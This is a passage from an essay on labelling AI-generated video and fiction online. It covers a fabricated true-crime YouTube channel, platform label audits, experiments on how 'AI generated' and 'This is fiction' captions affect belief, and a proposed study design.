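In August 2024, people wrote to The Denver Post to ask why it had never covered the murder of Richard Engelbert, an estate agent in Littleton, Colorado. They had seen a 26-minute YouTube video about the murder that had almost two million views. According to 404 Media's *A 'True Crime' Documentary Series Has Millions of Views*, the reporter Elizabeth Hernandez called several law enforcement officials and confirmed that the murder was made up.

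The video came from True Crime Case Files, a channel with more than 150 AI-generated stories and no notice that they were fiction or that AI had produced them. In *The biggest plot twist in a viral 'true crime' story?* (Larson, 2025), the channel's creator says that true crime is a genre and that his videos were "an absurdist art form". Futurism reports that he put strange details into the stories, supposedly to signal to viewers that they were fiction. Such details are a poor signal in true crime because its audience comes for crimes that are hard to believe.

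The messages to the newspaper are better evidence that viewers believed the video than most comments or complaints are, because someone who knew it was fiction would be unlikely to ask a newsroom why it had missed the story. But the messages don't show what share of viewers believed it. YouTube eventually deleted the channel under its rules against child sexual exploitation, a charge the creator disputes, rather than for presenting fiction as fact.

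The channel was much smaller than those that followed. Indicator identified 24 YouTube channels that mainly post AI-generated courtroom, legal or police bodycam scenes and together have over 1.7 billion views. Some of the videos carried YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" label and others had none. A few were labeled "Auto-dubbed", which would lead viewers to think that only the soundtrack had changed.

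### A real report with an invented presenter

On 20 October 2025, Channel 4 broadcast *Will AI Take My Job?*, a documentary that set people in medicine, law, fashion and music against machines. Its AI-generated presenter seemed to report from several locations. Channel 4 called the programme a deliberate stunt. The presenter told viewers "I'm not real" in the closing moments, according to TheWrap's *Surprise! AI News Anchor Hosts UK Channel 4 Special*.

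The contests in the Channel 4 programme took place, so a fiction label would have been wrong. Only a label saying that the reporter was AI-generated could have corrected the viewers' mistake, and it came at the end. Anyone who switched off early may still think they watched a human reporter, though they would be no worse informed about AI and jobs. TVBEurope reports that the programme met Channel 4's guidelines on transparency. EU law would now require a notice by the time viewers first saw the reporter. There seems to be no survey of how many viewers guessed that she was AI-generated.

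### A third of the deep fakes

These cases show how labels fail but not how often. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, using the European Commission's July guidelines to decide what counted as a deep fake. In late August they collected 10,722 public posts by searching for words related to AI and to public risks, such as "flood" and "war". Three of the researchers then examined a random 500 by hand.

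Of the 400 posts that came from the risk words, 43 were identified as deep fakes, and only 14 of these (33%) had a platform's AI label. With so few cases, the true share for such posts could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The deep fakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

The researchers classed a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had judged genuine or unclear turned out to carry an AI label. In those cases, the label gave viewers information that specialists could not get by looking. Ordinary viewers need labels at least as much. In an experiment by Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, 87 people mistook clips generated from a text prompt for real footage 57% of the time, and recognized real footage as real only 64% of the time.

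Rijsbosch and colleagues also tested the platforms directly. On 21 September they used ten popular AI tools to make realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded the files without declaring them as AI and checked for labels after 24 hours. The table shows the results, along with the share of AI labels in the larger collection that viewers could see without opening a post's description.

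| Platform | Test uploads that got a label | Labels visible straight away |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 82% |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%, although 15 of the 17 files contained a machine-readable sign of their origin. Instagram labelled the most, but viewers have to open the description to find many of its labels. The overall result is still a clear improvement on the test in The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), in which only one of the eight apps told users that the video wasn't real.

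The auditors looked for disclosures of AI, so they would presumably have counted a drama as unlabelled if it had "This is fiction" across the picture but no AI label. Nobody has done a similar audit of fiction labels.

### What copying removes

When someone re-uploads a video, the new post loses the platform's AI label and the original post's text. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) describes one such case, a video of a ship engulfed by a huge wave. Copies with an AI label had been online since at least March, but in October an X account posted one that people could take for real. By then no one could say who had made the video.

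Data attached to a file is more easily lost than a visible mark in the picture. Many AI tools attach a signed record of the tool used and the editing history, in a format called C2PA, but screenshots don't include it and some platforms remove it. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts, most of these records were missing. Of the four platforms, only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded files.

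Some generators also hide a watermark in the image itself, which lasts better. Lead Stories got a positive result for Google's watermark, SynthID, from just a thumbnail of the doe video. A platform that checked every upload for such watermarks could restore the AI label on a repost, but it could not restore a fiction label this way, because the watermarks record only how a file was made.

### Noticing the label

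People look at labels in a laboratory. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 30 people who looked at real and AI-generated faces. The faces were labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", or had no label. Participants' eyes stopped more often but more briefly on labelled faces, and total viewing time did not increase. Labelled faces also produced a larger early brain response linked to detecting a mismatch. Brain responses to AI-generated and real faces did not clearly differ, so the label was often the only clue participants had to whether a face was real.

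A person in a laboratory can look at a single face without hurrying, but social media users typically spend a few seconds on a post, as Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) point out in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. In their focus groups with 18 people in the EU and the United States, many participants had never noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them.

Comments on social media videos suggest the same. *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026) describes at least 11 accounts that mainly posted AI-generated videos of soldiers weeping or freezing at their posts. The accounts had 29.6 million views in total. Some of the videos had AI labels, yet commenters didn't seem to realise that the soldiers were invented. They may have missed the label, or thought it meant that AI had only improved the picture. Viewers who understood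 the label may not have commented. We can't tell from the comments which of these happened, but researchers can run experiments that put the label where everyone will see it and measure its effect.

### What "AI generated" does to belief

AI labels have small effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* reports an experiment in which a line attributing an article to ChatGPT lowered its rated accuracy by only 0.163 points on a five-point scale. The participants were a random sample of 3,861 British adults, more representative than the volunteers in most such studies. The label also made them less interested in the policy the article described, universal basic income, but no less supportive of it and no more worried about misinformation in general. Half the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI, which weakened the label's effect, although the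 researchers had expected the explanation to strengthen it.

Wittenberg and colleagues compared label wordings in two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw a post with a misleading AI-generated image, did an unrelated task and then rated how much they believed the post's claim. In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, which put a typical person who saw it at about the 44th percentile of belief in the group without a label. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, significantly more than "AI-Generated". "False" lowered it by 0.23, but the difference from "AI-Generated" could have been due to chance.

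The second experiment varied two pieces of information separately. Telling people that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.18 on average, and warning them that the image "could mislead people" lowered it by 0.14. Together they lowered it by 0.34 compared with no label. So a warning is not clearly better than a statement of origin, and using both seems to help most. But all the images were misleading, so the experiments could not show whether the labels made people better at judging images or just more suspicious of them.

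Other researchers found that labels had no effect on belief. In two experiments with political images, described in *It Works When It Works*, AI labels convinced people that humans had played less part in making an image but did not change whether they thought it was true. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested written arguments about public policy on 1,601 Americans. The arguments moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average, whether the label named AI or a human expert as the writer, even though most participants believed the label, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*. In another experiment, reported by The Debrief, more than 400 people judged science posts, and an AI label made false posts more credible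 and accurate ones less so. This is a single result from a fairly small sample.

A label that doesn't change what people believe hasn't necessarily failed, since an AI-written argument can be a good one. But these results are another reason not to rely on an AI label to tell people that something is fiction.

### The cost to true stories

Labels can also make people doubt true content when they read more into the label than it says. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label lowered the perceived accuracy of both true and false headlines. Participants rated the labeled headlines lower because they assumed that AI had produced the whole story without human help, not because they took "AI-generated" to mean "false".

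*Unspectacular Feed* summarises an experiment in which Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar drawback to labelling images. The 1,354 participants each judged 24 posts, of which half were true and half had AI-generated images. When an AI-generated image accompanied a false claim, participants rejected the claim 84.9% of the time if the image was labelled and 82.1% if it was not. But labels also made them less likely to believe true claims with labelled images and more likely to believe false claims with photographs. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. For someone with no leaning towards either answer, it amounts to about 58% correct with labels and 59% without (calculated from the published scores).

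The extra trust in unlabelled posts is a form of the implied truth effect, which researchers first described for fact-checkers' warnings. When some false posts carry a warning, readers may assume that somebody has checked the others and found them accurate. That assumption is less justified with AI labels, because nobody has checked whether an unlabelled post is true. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 participants in which seeing labels on only some content made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts with true claims.

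The effect doesn't always appear. Altay and Gilardi tested for it with headlines and didn't find it, perhaps because people expect a picture to be stronger evidence than a headline. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, labels had no detectable effect on trust in true claims shown with unlabelled photographs. That trust should also have risen if people simply trusted everything without a label.

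Where the effect occurs, it might help the two-thirds of deepfakes that the audit found had no label, as well as dramas filmed with actors.

Users still want AI labels. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, three-quarters of the participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms. Most of these participants also thought they had spotted AI-generated images without a label, including 67% of those for whom every label was correct. The question was leading, but the answers suggest that people may distrust a labelling system even when it works perfectly.

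### Twenty views

Before his murder stories, the creator of True Crime Case Files made parodies of sentimental television romances, such as "Romance and Reindeer", and labelled them as AI parody. He told Larson that the most popular got perhaps 20 views. He then dropped the label, switched to murder, gained about 100,000 subscribers and earned enough to live on. He concluded that people won't watch videos with an AI label. His experience doesn't show this, because he changed the subject as well, and the murder stories would probably have drawn more viewers than the parodies however they were labelled. But other creators who share his belief could still leave off the label, even if the belief is wrong.

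Honest creators also worry about how viewers will react to labels. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a maker of finance and economics posts who had used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout, but had not disclosed it for fear that viewers would assume AI had generated the whole post and scroll past. The evidence on whether labels reduce engagement is mixed. Wittenberg and colleagues found that an origin label had little effect on what people said they would like or share, but Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which labelled posts attracted less engagement.

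*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how creators decide whether to disclose their use of AI. In the model, viewers value a video less if it has an AI label, and even less if the platform reveals that its creator hid the use of AI. The platform detects only some of the creators who hide it, and can punish those it detects.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a video would earn $100 without an AI label and $80 with one. If the platform detects undisclosed AI use and only adds the missing label, the creator earns $80, the same as if they had disclosed it. Concealment therefore pays on average unless being caught carries an extra cost. That cost must exceed about $13 if platforms catch 61% of such videos, the share of test uploads they labelled, and $40 if they catch one in three.

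Wu and colleagues conclude that a platform gains from requiring disclosure only when AI content is moderately valuable and moderately cheaper to make. Creators as a group earn less under such a rule, even when the platform gains. The model doesn't include viewers who mistake fiction for fact, the people a fiction label would protect.

How many viewers a maker loses by disclosing that a video is fiction depends on why they are watching. Those who watch only because they believe a murder is real will leave when they learn that it isn't, but those who want a good story may stay, as many of *lonelygirl15*'s viewers did. An AI label might also drive away some of the viewers who want a good story, if they dislike AI. This gives an honest dramatist a reason to prefer "This is fiction" without mentioning AI.

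### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment seems to have tested both "This is fiction" and "AI generated" on the same realistic video. The closest experiments compared label wordings on still images (Wittenberg and colleagues), tested satire labels on written posts, and tested deepfake warnings on a fake confession.

Researchers could test the labels on a ninety-second AI-generated version of the dam bulletin. They would divide viewers at random into four groups. One group would see no label, and the others would see "AI generated", "This is fiction" or both. The captions should match in size and position and stay on screen throughout, so that only the wording differs. Participants should come across the clip among ordinary posts in a scrolling feed, because a video on an otherwise empty page gets more attention than it normally would.

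Afterwards, everyone would answer separate questions about whether the dam had failed and whether AI had made the video, because an average "credibility" score would not distinguish the two. The researchers should also ask what the caption was, whether participants would warn a relative or share the clip, and how much they had enjoyed it, to test the satirists' complaint that labels spoil the work. A question about how engineers inspect real dams would detect any background beliefs that the label had not corrected. Asking some participants only after two weeks would show whether they remembered the flood better than the caption.

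Suppose 30% of viewers believe the flood is real when the label says "AI generated", and 20% believe it when the label says "This is fiction". The researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the percentages were 25% and 20%, they would need nearly 1,100 in each group.

Two more videos would test whether the labels have unwanted effects. The first is an accurate AI reconstruction of a real dam failure, shown with either an "AI generated" caption or no caption, to measure how many people the label leads to doubt that the disaster happened. The second is the bulletin with human actors and no caption. Some people would see it in a feed where other videos carry AI labels, and the rest would see it in a feed with no AI labels. This would test for the implied truth effect, in which labeling some videos makes the unlabeled ones more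 believable.
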